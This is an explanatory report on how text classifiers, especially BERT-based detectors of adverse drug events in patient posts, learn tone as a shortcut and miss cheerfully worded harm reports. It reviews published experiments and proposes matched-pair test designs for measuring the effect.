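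Overall accuracy can hide the errors a shortcut causes, even when the test set includes some texts that break the correlation. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, had a language model rewrite film reviews in either Gen Z slang or mock-Shakespearean English. In the training data with the strongest link between style and sentiment, slang went with positive reviews and mock-Shakespearean English with negative ones 90% of the time. BERT's accuracy was about 0.90 overall but about 0.27 on the worst of the four combinations of style and sentiment. The unusual combinations were presumably rare in the texts used to calculate the overall figure, because four groups of equal size could average at most 0.82 with one of them at 0.27.

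### Reversing the link at test time

One can test whether a classifier relies on tone by using data where tone no longer predicts the label. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu et al., 2025) did this for misinformation detection, in which a classifier decides whether a text is true or false. Researchers had previously added sentiment features to improve these classifiers, as they had for detecting side effects.

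The study tested seven detectors on 16 datasets of up to 1,000 texts each, including rumours on Twitter, celebrity news and claims about Covid vaccines. Two were prompted models released in 2024, Mistral and Llama 3. Two others used BERT and its successor DeBERTa to turn each text into numbers, and trained a small network to classify the result. BERT and DeBERTa stayed fixed, so this involved less training than full fine-tuning. The last three, CMTR, DisC and CATCH, used methods that might reduce reliance on irrelevant features.

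Wan and colleagues first used the texts in their original wording. They labeled each text as positive, negative or neutral with a sentiment classifier and set the neutral ones aside. They then trained the detectors only on texts with one pairing of tone and label, such as false texts with a positive tone and true texts with a negative one, and tested them only on texts with the opposite pairing. For comparison, they trained the same detectors on an equally large random selection of texts.

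The effect varied widely between datasets. On one set of Twitter rumours, DeBERTa's accuracy was 31.0%, compared with 89.7% after training on the random selection. On the vaccine claims it was 90.2% compared with 96.1%, and on one set of news articles it was 100% both times. But the test sets contained only 8 to 51 texts, and the figures are the best of five runs, so the result for any one dataset is unreliable.

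Wan and colleagues had Llama 3 write a positive and a negative version of every text, keeping the content the same, to get larger test sets and control the tone directly. One original text falsely claims that a shark is on a freeway in Houston. The positive version calls this a "fin-tastic surprise", and the negative version calls it "absolutely disgusting".

They gave every true text one tone and every false text the other during training, then reversed the pairing for the test. They also ran the experiment with the two tones swapped and averaged the results, so the figures do not depend on whether the false texts in training were positive or negative. The table shows average accuracy over the 16 datasets, in per cent.

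| Detector | Original texts, ordinary split | Rewritten texts, pairing reversed at test |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.1 | 9.1 |
| DeBERTa | 80.2 | 19.2 |
| CMTR | 76.9 | 10.7 |
| DisC | 78.4 | 8.9 |
| CATCH | 78.2 | 17.0 |
| Mistral (prompted) | 53.9 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3 (prompted) | 58.8 | 52.6 |

BERT scored 9.1%, so it got ten out of eleven texts wrong. A detector that had learned nothing would score about 50%, because there are two possible answers. BERT's score was closer to the 0% that a detector would get by going entirely by tone, since tone always pointed to the wrong answer in the test. Yet BERT scored 78.1% when nobody had tied tone to the label. The three methods that might have reduced the problem did little better than BERT's 9.1%.

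The two prompted models lost 2 and 6 points. They were not trained on the task, so they could not learn the false pairing from it, and their small losses came from how they responded to the rewritten wording. They also started with much lower accuracy. Mistral's 53.9% was barely better than guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose.

Wan and colleagues checked whether the rewriting had damaged the texts by training and testing detectors on the rewritten texts without the false pairing. Accuracy changed little. They also showed three experts 200 pairs of texts and asked whether the two texts in each pair stated the same fact. Half the pairs consisted of a text and its rewritten version, and half were random. The experts gave the expected answer 91.2% of the time on average. The random pairs were presumably easy, so most of the errors may involve rewritten texts, perhaps as many as 18% of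 those texts. Even that many faulty rewrites could not bring accuracy down to 9.1%.

Further results support the explanation that the detectors had learned tone. DeBERTa's accuracy on the reversed test for the vaccine claims fell as training went on. When Wan and colleagues mixed texts with the test pairing into the training data, accuracy rose with the share of these texts and approached 100% when they made up nearly all of the data. The detectors also became more confident as their answers got worse, so a developer could not have recognised the failure from their confidence.

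Wan and colleagues then had the trained detectors sort ordinary sentences into positive and negative ones, using 2,000 examples from each of two standard sentiment datasets. Accuracy was up to 26.7% (apparently meaning percentage points) higher than before the training on rewritten texts. Nobody had given the detectors sentiment labels, but they had learned to recognise sentiment because it predicted which texts were labelled false. BERT and DeBERTa stayed fixed throughout, so their output must already have contained the information about tone that the small network learned to use.

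Features other than sentiment also worked as shortcuts. When Wan and colleagues tied the label to formal or informal language, BERT scored 8.8%, and when they tied it to simple or complex words, it scored 7.0%. But when they tied the label to whether Llama 3 had been asked to write as a young or an old person, BERT still scored 73.4%. Experts could not tell the young and old versions apart, so the text probably contained little that BERT could use as a shortcut.

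These experiments show how heavily a classifier can rely on tone, but not how often this happens in practice, because Wan and colleagues imposed the link and made it perfect. In real datasets, the strength of the link varies a great deal. In the Twitter rumours, 151 of 500 false texts and 144 of 500 true ones were negative, so a detector would gain little from tone. In the vaccine claims, 239 of 500 false texts and 56 of 500 true ones were negative, so the link was strong even though nobody had imposed it.

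### Whether tone is legitimate evidence

A classifier is arguably right to use tone, because in the invented data a negative post is nine times as likely to report an ADE as any other post. A person who had to skim 10,000 posts in an afternoon would probably, and reasonably, start with the negative ones.

*CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that can remove shortcuts but can also strengthen them, because a shortcut can improve accuracy when the data in use resemble the training data. This could happen when a model trained on one hospital's records is used in the same hospital. Gardner and colleagues also concede that relying on the word "amazing", which usually signals a positive film review, is sensible if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately.

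Gardner and colleagues, however, propose a much stricter standard for testing whether a machine understands language, under which no single word should reveal anything about the label. They argue that context can always change what a word contributes. By this standard, even "nausea" is a spurious cue for an ADE, since a patient may write "no nausea so far". This is reasonable for a test of understanding, but it doesn't much help someone deciding which cues a screening program may use, because it counts both "nausea" and "ugh" as spurious.

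In reply to Gardner and colleagues, *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes words that only correlate with the label from words that affect it. Suppose reviewers in some dataset like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" appear more often in positive reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the sentiment the same, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" does not. Both words are informative, but the label is *invariant* to the first change. Similarly, a patient's report of a racing heart still describes an ADE if we make its tone cheerful, but not if we replace the racing heart with a good night's sleep.

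Eisenstein argues that links like the one between "pizza" and a review's sentiment are also less likely to last, because how often people say something tends to change from one setting to another, while the meanings of words are fairly stable. Another group of reviewers might dislike pizza, but they would probably still use "amazing" as praise. How often people sound unhappy when they report side effects likewise depends on who is writing, where, and about which drug.

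Tone is therefore legitimate evidence of harm only where the link between them is the same as it was in the training data. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, tested what happens when such a link changes. They trained BERT to predict whether readers found an Amazon review of clothing, shoes or jewellery helpful, and used the star rating as a measure of sentiment. They set different thresholds for positive and negative reviews, so that 30% of the positive ones and 70% of the negative ones were labelled helpful. The link between sentiment and label was therefore only partial, unlike the one that Wan and colleagues imposed.

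BERT's accuracy fell steeply on test sets where the link between sentiment and helpfulness was weaker or reversed. When 80% of the positive reviews and 20% of the negative ones counted as helpful, BERT did worse than chance. A rule based on sentiment alone would have been right 70% of the time in training and 20% of the time on this test set. Changing the thresholds also changed which reviews counted as helpful. That may explain part of the fall, but it would not by itself push accuracy below chance.

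The shortcut can cause errors even when negative tone is still evidence of an ADE. Suppose that the classifier from the invented example encounters posts about a new drug that patients love. As before, 9% of the posts report an ADE, but now only 30% of the ADE posts are negative, as are 10% of the other posts. The correct weight for negative tone is ln(0.30 / 0.10) = +1.10, close to the +1.16 that the classifier learned. But the correct weight for any other tone is now ln(0.70 / 0.90) = −0.25, and the classifier still uses −1.32. This penalty is too large, and it now applies to 70% of the ADE posts instead of 20%. The classifier gives a cheerful post about a racing heart a 24% chance of reporting an ADE, when the correct figure is 48%.

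This weakens the argument from the hospital. Monitoring is meant to find unknown harms, often of new drugs, and people who take a new drug may feel quite differently about it than the patients in the training data felt about theirs. The hospital's records will also change when its doctors start prescribing a new drug. A developer can check whether the link between tone and harm is stable across old drugs, but can only assume that it holds for a new one.

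A classifier may still need to use some emotional words. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish features that are irrelevant to a label from features that are necessary but not sufficient. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a film review is positive, because replacing it leaves the label unchanged. The word "not" doesn't determine the label by itself, but removing it can reverse the meaning of the sentence, so even a perfect reader has to take it into account. They measure how necessary a feature is with the *probability of necessity*, which is the chance that the label would change if one replaced the feature with something else that fits the context.

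For most adverse drug events (ADEs), a cheerful tone is irrelevant to the label. But when some patients welcome an effect, such as weight loss, the emotional words are needed to decide the label. Veitch and colleagues proved a related general result. A classifier whose answers never change with a factor such as sentiment may have to discard information that would be useful in every setting. In their example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which really are more helpful.

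A classifier therefore needs the patient's feeling about the effect, and their feeling about the drug as a whole is a poor substitute. Language models can confuse feelings about different things. Zhou and colleagues trained BERT to predict how a reviewer had rated a beer's *palate* (how it feels in the mouth). They attached to each palate review a separate aroma review with the same rating. BERT was right 91.2% of the time on test reviews with matching ratings, but only 69.5% of the time when the aroma ratings no longer matched. It had partly learned to predict the palate rating from the aroma review.

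## How favourably written reports are missed

The number of cheerful side-effect reports a classifier misses depends partly on how common such reports are and partly on how plainly patients describe what happened.

### Why people sound pleased about a side effect

Patients who report side effects are often relieved that the drug works. *Patient Perceptions of Ozempic (Semaglutide) for Weight Loss* (Armanious, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) quotes a reviewer who has had nausea, stomach pain, vomiting, diarrhoea and constipation, but who writes "I am happy with the weight loss, so am learning to manage these" and rates the drug 8 out of 10. *Examining Public Sentiments and Attitudes Toward COVID-19 Vaccination* (Chandrasekaran, Desai and colleagues, 2022) reports similar tweets about vaccines. In one, the writer lists fever, aches and brain fog, then adds "But man am I glad I got it". A human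 reader can easily recognise the harm in both texts, because the writers name their symptoms and are plainly pleased about something else.

Other patients joke, or thank the drug, as in the tweet about fluoxetine and the 14-hour nap. A joke doesn't always make the wording positive. *Vaccine Adverse Event Mining of Twitter Conversations* (Khademi Habibabadi, Delir Haghighi and colleagues, 2022) quotes a pregnant woman who can't lie on her left side because her vaccinated arm is sore, and can't lie in any other position for other reasons. She ends with "let the third trimester moaning begin!" She is joking, but most of her words are about discomfort, so a classifier that relies on negative wording would probably find this report.

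Irony is more of a problem, because the writer uses positive words to express displeasure. In one of Korkontzelos and colleagues' examples, the writer is a "zombie" from the antipsychotic quetiapine, has a work call in 45 minutes, and calls this a "Perfect combination". People can also disagree about whether a post is ironic. The same paper's example of a positive tweet comes from someone with three days of the antidepressant trazodone left and no refills, who adds "GREEAAATTT!", which most readers would probably take as sarcasm.

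Patients also play symptoms down. *The Ethics of Ozempic and Wegovy* quotes a reviewer who had "some mild nausea, nothing terrible" and is "Really happy so far". *A Qualitative Analysis of Patient Experiences Using Semaglutide 2.4 mg* quotes a Reddit user who writes, "The severe nausea I had when first starting has improved a lot." When patients say a symptom has improved on a drug, they usually mean the symptom it treats, so a classifier may also mislabel the nausea as the reason this patient started semaglutide.

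### Positive words in missed posts

The program built by Korkontzelos and colleagues missed 85 of the 277 ADRs in the Twitter test posts with all the added features, and 88 without them. The researchers quote five posts from Twitter and DailyStrength that it got wrong. One begins "loved it, except for" and goes on to say that the writer could not be woken at night. Another begins "Worked VERY well at first", but the writer can now hardly tell that they are taking the drug. The researchers thought the positive words had probably misled the program in these two cases. They attributed its error on the fluoxetine tweet to irony.

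They did not test this explanation, though they could easily have done so by changing "loved it" to "hated it" and running the program again. They also point out that both posts describe the problem indirectly, which makes it hard to recognise whatever the tone. In the second post, the problem is that the drug has stopped working. The annotators marked this as an ADR, but it is quite different from a harm such as nausea.

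Korkontzelos and colleagues attribute the other two misses mainly to vague descriptions of the reaction, but these posts also contain positive wording. One thanks another user before saying that coming off Effexor is "NOT fun", and the other says that the drug "Seemed to help at the beginning". So all five posts contain something positive. This would be good evidence that positive wording contributes to misses if such wording were rare in the posts where the program did find the reaction, but the researchers did not make that comparison. Alhuzali and Ananiadou's later network did flag the "loved it" post.

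The positive words and the roundabout descriptions may also have caused the errors together.

### How tone changes the decision

In the invented collection of 10,000 posts, the odds that a post reports an ADE are 9 to 91 before the classifier processes its text. If the post contains a phrase such as "couldn't be woken", and such phrases are 15 times as common in ADE posts as in the rest, the odds rise to 15 × 9/91 = 1.48, or a 60% chance.

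The classifier also uses tone. With the weights from the earlier example, a negative tone multiplies the odds by 3.2, and any other tone multiplies them by 0.27.

| | Odds of an ADE | Chance of an ADE | Flagged at a 50% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone ignored | 1.48 | 60% | Yes |
| Negative tone | 4.75 | 83% | Yes |
| Positive tone | 0.40 | 28% | No |

The classifier therefore detects the report from the sleeper who complains but misses the report from the one who "loved it", although both describe the same effect in the same words.

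To reach a 50% probability of being a harm report, a cheerful post needs content that multiplies the odds by about 38, while a negative post needs a factor of only 3.2. Five listed symptoms, as in the Ozempic review, might well be enough for a cheerful post, but one vague symptom mentioned in passing probably would not be.

Lowering the threshold to 25% would catch the cheerful post. But the classifier already assigns a negative post a 24% chance of reporting harm based on tone alone, so it would flag almost any complaint with the slightest hint of a symptom. Reviewers would have many more posts to read, and most of the extra ones would be false alarms.

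False alarms also occur at the 50% threshold. For example, someone might write, "Third time the pharmacy has lost my Zoloft refill. Sick of this, what a headache." If "sick" and "headache" together are four times as common in ADE posts as in other posts, the classifier's estimated chance of an ADE is 28% when it ignores tone and 56% when it includes the negative tone. With tone included, it flags the post, although the writer is complaining only about the pharmacy.

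Khademi Habibabadi and colleagues labelled one real tweet as reporting no vaccine reaction, though it looks even more like a report of harm. The writer says childhood vaccinations made them go grey, lose their hair and gain weight, and then explains that they have "started aging instead of dying as a baby".

### Why the loss barely affects test scores

Annotators found only one favourably written report among 1,000 tweets from MacPhail and colleagues' dataset. A sample of that size should contain about 87 ADEs, so a classifier that missed every favourable report would lose only about one percentage point of recall.

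A developer would probably not notice this. MacPhail and colleagues kept a fifth of their 28,468 tweets for testing, about 5,700 tweets with roughly 500 ADEs. Their two models found about 68% of these. With 500 cases, chance can move a recall of 68% by about 4 points in either direction. If favourable reports were as common in the test set as the annotators found, it would contain about six of them, too few to reveal much even if the developer scored them separately.

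But the 95% confidence interval for one case in 1,000 is about 0.03 to 5.6 cases, so the loss of recall could be anywhere from almost zero to about 6 percentage points.

The annotators' count may also have been too low. They were looking for other features too, including negation, and also found only one case of negation. Yet the collection included up to 246 tweets that other researchers had rewritten to deny a side effect, so a random 1,000 should have contained about nine. The sample may have been taken before the rewritten tweets were added. Or the annotators may have counted only the clearest cases, and so may have missed some favourable reports too.

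### Vaccines and weight-loss drugs

Favourable reports seem to be much more common when people are glad to have had the treatment. Chandrasekaran and colleagues analysed 2.94 million tweets about COVID-19 vaccines from January to April 2021, and a program grouped 307,556 of them under symptoms and side effects after vaccination. Each week, 40% to 45% of the tweets in this group were negative, so more than half were neutral or positive, even though the average sentiment score was below zero throughout. Chandrasekaran and colleagues add that people often mentioned side effects together with their happiness at being protected, as when one person wrote that "24 hours of chills and fever was worth it".

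This doesn't mean that more than half of the people with side effects reported them favourably, because the topic also includes people who said they had none, and neutral tweets aren't favourable. Favourable reports may also have been undercounted. VADER, the program that scored the tweets, relies on a list of positive and negative words, so words for symptoms may have lowered the scores of tweets from grateful people.

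Armanious and colleagues come closer to measuring how often satisfied patients report harm, though on a much smaller scale. They read 60 Drugs.com reviews of Ozempic, posted between February and June 2023 by people taking it for weight loss. They divided the 54 reviews that included a rating into a higher group (8 to 10 points) and a lower group (1 to 7 points), with 27 reviews in each.

| | Higher ratings (27) | Lower ratings (27) |
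|---|---|---|
| Nausea and other stomach or bowel complaints | 19 | 16 |
| Other physical symptoms | 15 | 22 |
| Little or no weight loss, or weight regained | 1 | 8 |

Stomach and bowel complaints were about as common among satisfied reviewers as among dissatisfied ones, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 35 rated reviews with such complaints, 19 came from the higher-rated group. Ratings depended more on whether the reviewer had lost weight. All six reviewers who said they would continue with the drug had stomach or bowel complaints, as did nine of the 14 who planned to stop.

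A classifier that missed every side effect mentioned by a satisfied reviewer would lose more than half of the stomach and bowel complaints here, rather than one point of recall. That is an upper limit, because reviews with high ratings are not always worded cheerfully. One reviewer who gave 8 points wrote, "The worst side effect for me was depression." The sample is also small, and people with strong opinions may be more likely to post a review.

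The gap between these results and those for the tweets MacPhail and colleagues studied is still very large, and differences between the websites may explain part of it. Drugs.com encourages reviewers to describe both benefits and adverse events, so a satisfied patient has a reason to mention nausea. Nobody asks Twitter users for both, and someone who is happy with a drug may not mention a mild side effect.

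Measuring the share of harm reports that are favourably written directly requires people to label the same posts for both tone and harm. In *Monitoring User Opinions and Side Effects on COVID-19 Vaccines in the Twittersphere*, Portelli, Scaboro and colleagues (2022) had three annotators do this for 1,000 tweets. The team used the labels to check one program for sentiment and another for symptoms, and reported the results separately. Counting how many of the tweets that reported a side effect were also positive would give a first estimate for vaccines.

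### Which harms go undercounted

Mild harms are probably the most affected, and MacPhail and colleagues give this as their reason for testing positive reports. These harms are also a large part of what patients' posts add to official reports. *AskGLP1* compared posts about semaglutide, tirzepatide and similar drugs with reports to the American regulator. The posts gave more prominence to everyday burdens such as fatigue and food aversion, while the official reports more often included some serious diagnoses, such as pancreatitis.

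Khademi Habibabadi and colleagues argue that minor reactions to vaccines may be as important to identify as severe ones, because an increase in minor reactions can be an early warning. More cases of fever, for instance, may mean more febrile seizures, the convulsions that fever can cause in young children.

Satisfied patients sometimes report serious harms too. Besides the reviewer with depression, another who rated Ozempic at 8 described pain in the upper right abdomen that spread to the back and came on a day or two after each injection. Such pain can be a sign of gallbladder disease, a known risk of the drug. A reviewer who needed their gallbladder removed rated Ozempic at 1. Patients may stay satisfied until they learn how serious a symptom is, and the reports they write before then are the most useful ones for a monitoring system to find.

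Tone can also distort comparisons between drugs. In *Areas of Interest and Attitudes Toward Antiobesity Drugs*, tweets about semaglutide had an average sentiment score of 79.67 (positive), while tweets about orlistat, another weight-loss drug, averaged 43.9 (neutral). Suppose a classifier finds 75% of ADEs reported in a negative tone and 35% of the others, and that two drugs each have 100 ADE reports. If 80 of the reports about the first drug are negative, the classifier finds 67 of them. If only 30 of the reports about the second, better-liked drug are negative, it finds 47, so that drug would seem to cause 30% less harm.

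Such an error could affect comparisons like AskGLP1's finding that Reddit posts mention nausea less often with tirzepatide than with semaglutide. There is no particular sign that it did, but ruling it out would require knowing the system's recall for each drug.

The undercount may vary as the tone of reports about a drug changes. This is a problem for someone who only watches for changes in those reports, to whom a constant undercount would matter less. Portelli and colleagues found that more than half of the tweets about the AstraZeneca vaccine were positive or neutral in December 2020 and January 2021, around the time of good news about its efficacy and approval. Over the whole period to September 2021, most were negative.

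With the same invented recall figures, suppose the negative share of ADE reports rises from 50% to 80% after bad publicity. The classifier would then flag 67 of every 100 ADE reports instead of 55, an apparent increase of 22% with no change in harm. If a drug became more popular and the negative share fell from 80% to 50%, the number of ADE reports could grow by 22% before the classifier flagged any more of them.

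## Building test cases with positive framing

A held-out set of tweets may contain only half a dozen favourable reports, so a developer who wants to test a classifier on them has to write or find more. The usual starting point for writing them is CheckList, a method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). They took the idea from software engineering, where testers check a program's outputs against the right answers without looking at its code.

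### CheckList's three types of test

A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple labelled examples that all target one behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a commercial sentiment model from Google sentences such as "I didn't love the food", and it got 76.4% of them wrong. A version for tone would consist of sentences like "Zoloft gives me weird dreams, but I'm so glad I started it", all with the label "ADE". (Zoloft is an antidepressant.)

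In an *invariance test*, the tester changes something that shouldn't affect the answer and checks that the answer stays the same. Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names in tweets to airlines, and Google's model failed on 20.8% of them. They counted a failure only if the answer changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1. To test tone, a developer could replace "ugh" with "haha" in "Day 3 on Zoloft and I've got a stiff neck, ugh". The test can be run on thousands of unlabelled posts. But a classifier that answers "no ADE" to both versions passes, so a labelled test is needed as well.

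In a *directional expectation test*, the change to the input should move the model's answer in a known direction. When Ribeiro and colleagues added phrases like "You are lame" to the airline tweets, Google's model rated 34.6% of them as noticeably more positive. To test the effect of tone, one could add "It does give me a stiff neck" to a cheerful post that reports no harm, such as "Loving Zoloft so far!" The predicted probability of an ADE should rise sharply. If it barely moves, the cheerful opening may be keeping it low.

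Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether the method helps people find faults. They gave 18 people two hours to test a version of BERT that recognises duplicate questions. Those without guidance wrote 5.8 tests on average, with about 7 cases each, and found 2.2 faults that they considered worth investigating. Those given a list of abilities to test and tools for filling in templates wrote 13.5 tests, with about 198 cases each, and found 6.2 such faults. A group with only the list found 5.5, so most of the benefit came from knowing what to look for, while the templates added many cases but few faults.

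### How MacPhail and colleagues built their test

MacPhail and colleagues applied the first type of test to side effects. They wrote 36 templates for favourable reports, such as "I'm taking {drug} and experiencing {ade}. Still, I am happy my symptoms have reduced." They turned these into 504 variants by swapping or removing the word that links the two halves. To keep the test manageable, they used one randomly chosen variant of each template.

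Every template has the label "ADE", although the annotation rules for the tweets require the patient to connect the effect to the drug. "Taking {drug} and experiencing {ade}" only implies that connection, and a strict annotator might want it stated, as in "{drug} gives me {ade}".

To fill the second blank, they took side effects from PsyTAR, a collection of 891 forum posts about four psychiatric drugs in which annotators had marked the ADEs. Software picked out the short noun phrases, because these fit most templates. This left 1,227 different effects, a little over a third of the total. "Gained 18 pound" was excluded because it is not a noun phrase. They kept the patients' spelling, so one effect in the test is "secretion under my toungue".

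Many of these effects would have sounded absurd in a cheerful sentence. MacPhail and colleagues give the example of a patient who always has severe pain in their hands on Cymbalta but is happy that their symptoms have reduced. They therefore went through the list by hand, collected 60 milder effects, and drew 15 of these at random. With five drug names, this gave

36 templates × 15 mild effects × 5 drug names = 2,700 test cases.

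The cases are less varied than that number suggests. The five names cover only three drugs, Zoloft, Cymbalta and Effexor, because Effexor also appears as "Effexor XR" and "effexorxr". The 15 effects include near-duplicates such as "sugar craving", "carbohydrate cravings" and "cravings for sweets", or "weird dreams" and "strange dreams". A single template accounts for 75 cases, so one awkward phrase can cause dozens of errors.

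The restriction to mild effects also means that the test contains none of the serious harms that satisfied patients sometimes report.

A larger problem is that the test has no matching cases with negative framing. If a classifier misses "I'm taking effexorxr and experiencing secretion under my toungue", followed by the happy sentence, the cause could be the tone, the unfamiliar spelling of the drug or the unusual symptom. The happy sentence also adds the fact that the drug is working, and "Still" suggests that the patient didn't welcome the effect. Because every case has the label "ADE", a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

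### Separating tone from harm

These problems largely disappear if the tester varies harm and tone independently, which takes four sentences for each drug and effect:

| | Positive wording | Negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Zoloft gives me neck pain. My refill took twenty minutes today, which is fantastic. | Zoloft gives me neck pain. My refill took twenty minutes today, which is awful. |
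| No harm | I take Zoloft at breakfast. My refill took twenty minutes today, which is fantastic. | I take Zoloft at breakfast. My refill took twenty minutes today, which is awful. |

Both sentences about neck pain are labeled "ADE" because the writer blames the drug for pain that hardly anyone would welcome. The wait at the pharmacy is irrelevant. The cheerful sentence about breakfast is labeled "no ADE" because it describes only a routine and a refill. The last sentence is a complaint about the wait, not the drug, so it is also labeled "no ADE".

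The two sentences in each row are a *matched pair*, meaning they report the same facts and differ only in tone, here by a single word. In each column the tone stays the same and only the harm changes, so "awful" is as common among the "ADE" cases as among the others.

A classifier that goes entirely by tone gets two of the four sentences right, the negative one with harm and the positive one without. A classifier that flags everything also gets two right, so accuracy cannot distinguish them, though the pattern of errors can. A stricter score passes a group of four only if all the answers are right, and both classifiers would score zero. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, call this kind of score *consistency*. The *tone gap*, which uses only the top row, is the recall on the negative versions minus the recall on the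 positive ones.

The remark about the refill expresses a feeling about something other than the drug. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) describes a similar way to test how language models answer questions, by adding one separate emotional sentence before or after the question without changing the right answer. With an antidepressant, that sentence cannot be about the writer's mood, because "I feel miserable today" could itself report a side effect.

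Real patients, however, are more often pleased with the drug than with the pharmacy. A second set of sentences could end with a comment on the drug, such as "I'm so pleased with it" or "I'm so fed up with it". These sentences are closer to real favourable reports but less controlled. Someone who is fed up with Zoloft presumably has a reason, and an annotator might reasonably suspect a side effect even in the sentence about breakfast. It seems best to use both sets and report their results separately.

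Choosing the sentence without harm also takes care. In the posts that Korkontzelos and colleagues used, the annotators marked a loss of effect as an adverse reaction, so "Zoloft stopped working" would count as a report of harm even though it seems to report no side effect. A classifier trained on labels like these would be right to flag the sentence, and a tester who meant it as a complaint without harm would wrongly count a false alarm.

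Other candidate sentences add a second difficulty. "Zoloft never gave me neck pain" requires the classifier to handle negation, and "I had neck pain before I started Zoloft" requires it to follow the order of events. If it fails on the cheerful version of either, tone may not be the reason. "I take Zoloft at breakfast" avoids this problem because it mentions no symptom. However, a classifier could then pass by flagging every post that contains the word "pain". The four sentences measure the influence of tone, and other tests are needed to establish whether the classifier captures the meaning of a post.

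Research on abusive language offers a precedent for half of this design. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) used 280 sentences from HateCheck, a collection of test cases for hate-speech detectors. All 280 contain very negative descriptions of a group of people. In half, the writer is hateful, and in the other half the writer objects to someone else's hatred, as in "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting." Over a wide range of thresholds, all three classifiers tested marked most of the sentences in each half as abusive.

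They also proposed a score that does not depend on the choice of threshold. They measured accuracy at every threshold and subtracted the area under the resulting curve from 1. When the two halves are equally large and the thresholds run from 0 to 1, this simplifies to

(1 − *d*) / 2,

where *d* is the average probability of abuse the classifier gives to the hateful sentences minus the average it gives to the others. The three classifiers scored 0.40, 0.41 and 0.50, so *d* was about 0.20 for the best of them and zero for the worst.

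Comparing probabilities would be useful for drugs too. If a cheerful ending lowers the probability of an ADE from 0.95 to 0.60, the classifier still detects the ADE at a 50% threshold, but the same shift would make it miss one in a vaguer post. The abuse test has no column of positive wording, so it can reveal false alarms over angry sentences but not missed abuse in friendly ones.

### Having people rewrite real posts

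Templates give the tester full control over harm and tone, and make it clear why each case has its label, but they produce stiff sentences. MacPhail and colleagues point out that a template that works well for most effects also yields "After taking cymbalta, I had weight gain", where a person would write "I gained weight". Their templates also leave out the hashtags, usernames and odd punctuation of real tweets. A classifier trained on tweets may do better or worse on such sentences for reasons unrelated to tone.

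An alternative is to have people rewrite real posts. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to do this with film reviews. The workers had to make a negative review positive, or the reverse, while keeping it coherent and changing nothing unnecessarily. Such rewrites are called *counterfactual* because they show how the text would have read if one thing about it had been different. Kaushik and colleagues read every rewrite, rejected about 2%, and ended up with 2,440 pairs. Each rewrite took about five minutes and cost 65 cents.

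In their task the tone was the label, so changing the tone changed the label. For side effects, the instruction would have to be different: make the post sound cheerful, but keep everything it reports about the drug and its effects.

This is harder than it sounds. Kaushik and colleagues' workers often changed the facts along with the tone, for instance by changing a rating from 3 stars to 8. Some suggested sarcasm by putting quotation marks around words of praise, which would make the tone ambiguous in a test of tone. Two workers who edited the same review also tended to change different words. On average, both had changed only 25.5% of the positions that at least one of them had changed, and 16.2% in the longest reviews. This variety makes a test less repetitive than templates would, but it also means that each pair makes the text more cheerful in a slightly different way.

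Gardner and colleagues prefer to have experts make the changes, ideally the people who created the dataset. To build a *contrast set*, the expert makes small edits to real test examples, typically so that their labels change. The expert works without looking at any model's answers, since edits chosen to fool one model would be a poor test of others. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 of them would take between 17 and 50 hours. Sentences that required a new grammatical analysis took about 15 minutes each.

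In the four-sentence design, replacing the neck pain with breakfast is an edit of this kind because it changes the label. Replacing "fantastic" with "awful" does not change the label and corresponds to CheckList's invariance test. An expert could make both edits to the same real post to get all four versions in a patient's own style.

In a real post, a patient may mention three symptoms, two drugs and a lost job, and the expert has to decide which of these to keep when removing the harm. Small edits also preserve any accidental clues in the original. Gardner and colleagues want to preserve them because the aim is to test the classifier on the kind of text it was built for, but these clues make errors harder to explain than they would be on a template.

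### Having a language model rewrite them

A language model can rewrite posts much faster and more cheaply than people. For *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) spent about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each. Experts reliably recognised the intended changes of sentiment and style in the rewrites that Wan and colleagues got from Llama 3, with an average kappa of 0.90.

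The model also changes things other than sentiment. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected spelling mistakes, even when told to change only the sentiment. Its cheerful versions of patients' complaints will therefore be better spelled than the originals, and a classifier may respond to the difference in spelling.

Their solution is to rewrite each text twice. Suppose the original post is cheerful. The model first writes a negative version, *N*, and then turns *N* back into a cheerful version, *P*. The tester ignores the original and calculates

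effect of tone = *p*(*N*) − *p*(*P*),

where *p* is the classifier's probability of an ADE. Both versions have been through the model, so both have corrected spelling, and the effect of the corrections cancels out.

Reber and colleagues tested this on a case with a known answer. They had a model score film reviews for quality and measured whether beginning with a vowel changed a review's score, which it should not. They then added spelling mistakes only to the reviews that began with a vowel. Comparing originals with single rewrites made the vowel seem to lower the score, and the apparent effect grew as they added more mistakes. Comparing the two rewrites gave an effect close to zero however many mistakes they added.

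The method assumes that the model makes the same unwanted changes in both directions of rewriting, which may well be false for side effects. The model might turn "terrible nausea" into "a touch of nausea" when making a post more cheerful, and do the opposite when making it gloomier. Then *N* and *P* describe different degrees of harm, and rewriting twice does not help.

Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026), in *TEMPER*, found a related problem with arithmetic questions. They trained a language model to rewrite questions in an emotional tone of adjustable strength while keeping all the numbers. An automatic check found the numbers and quantities intact in 98.7% of the rewrites at the lowest setting, but in only 0.2% at the highest. Testers who rewrite patients' reports in a very cheerful tone should therefore expect symptoms to be altered or lost.

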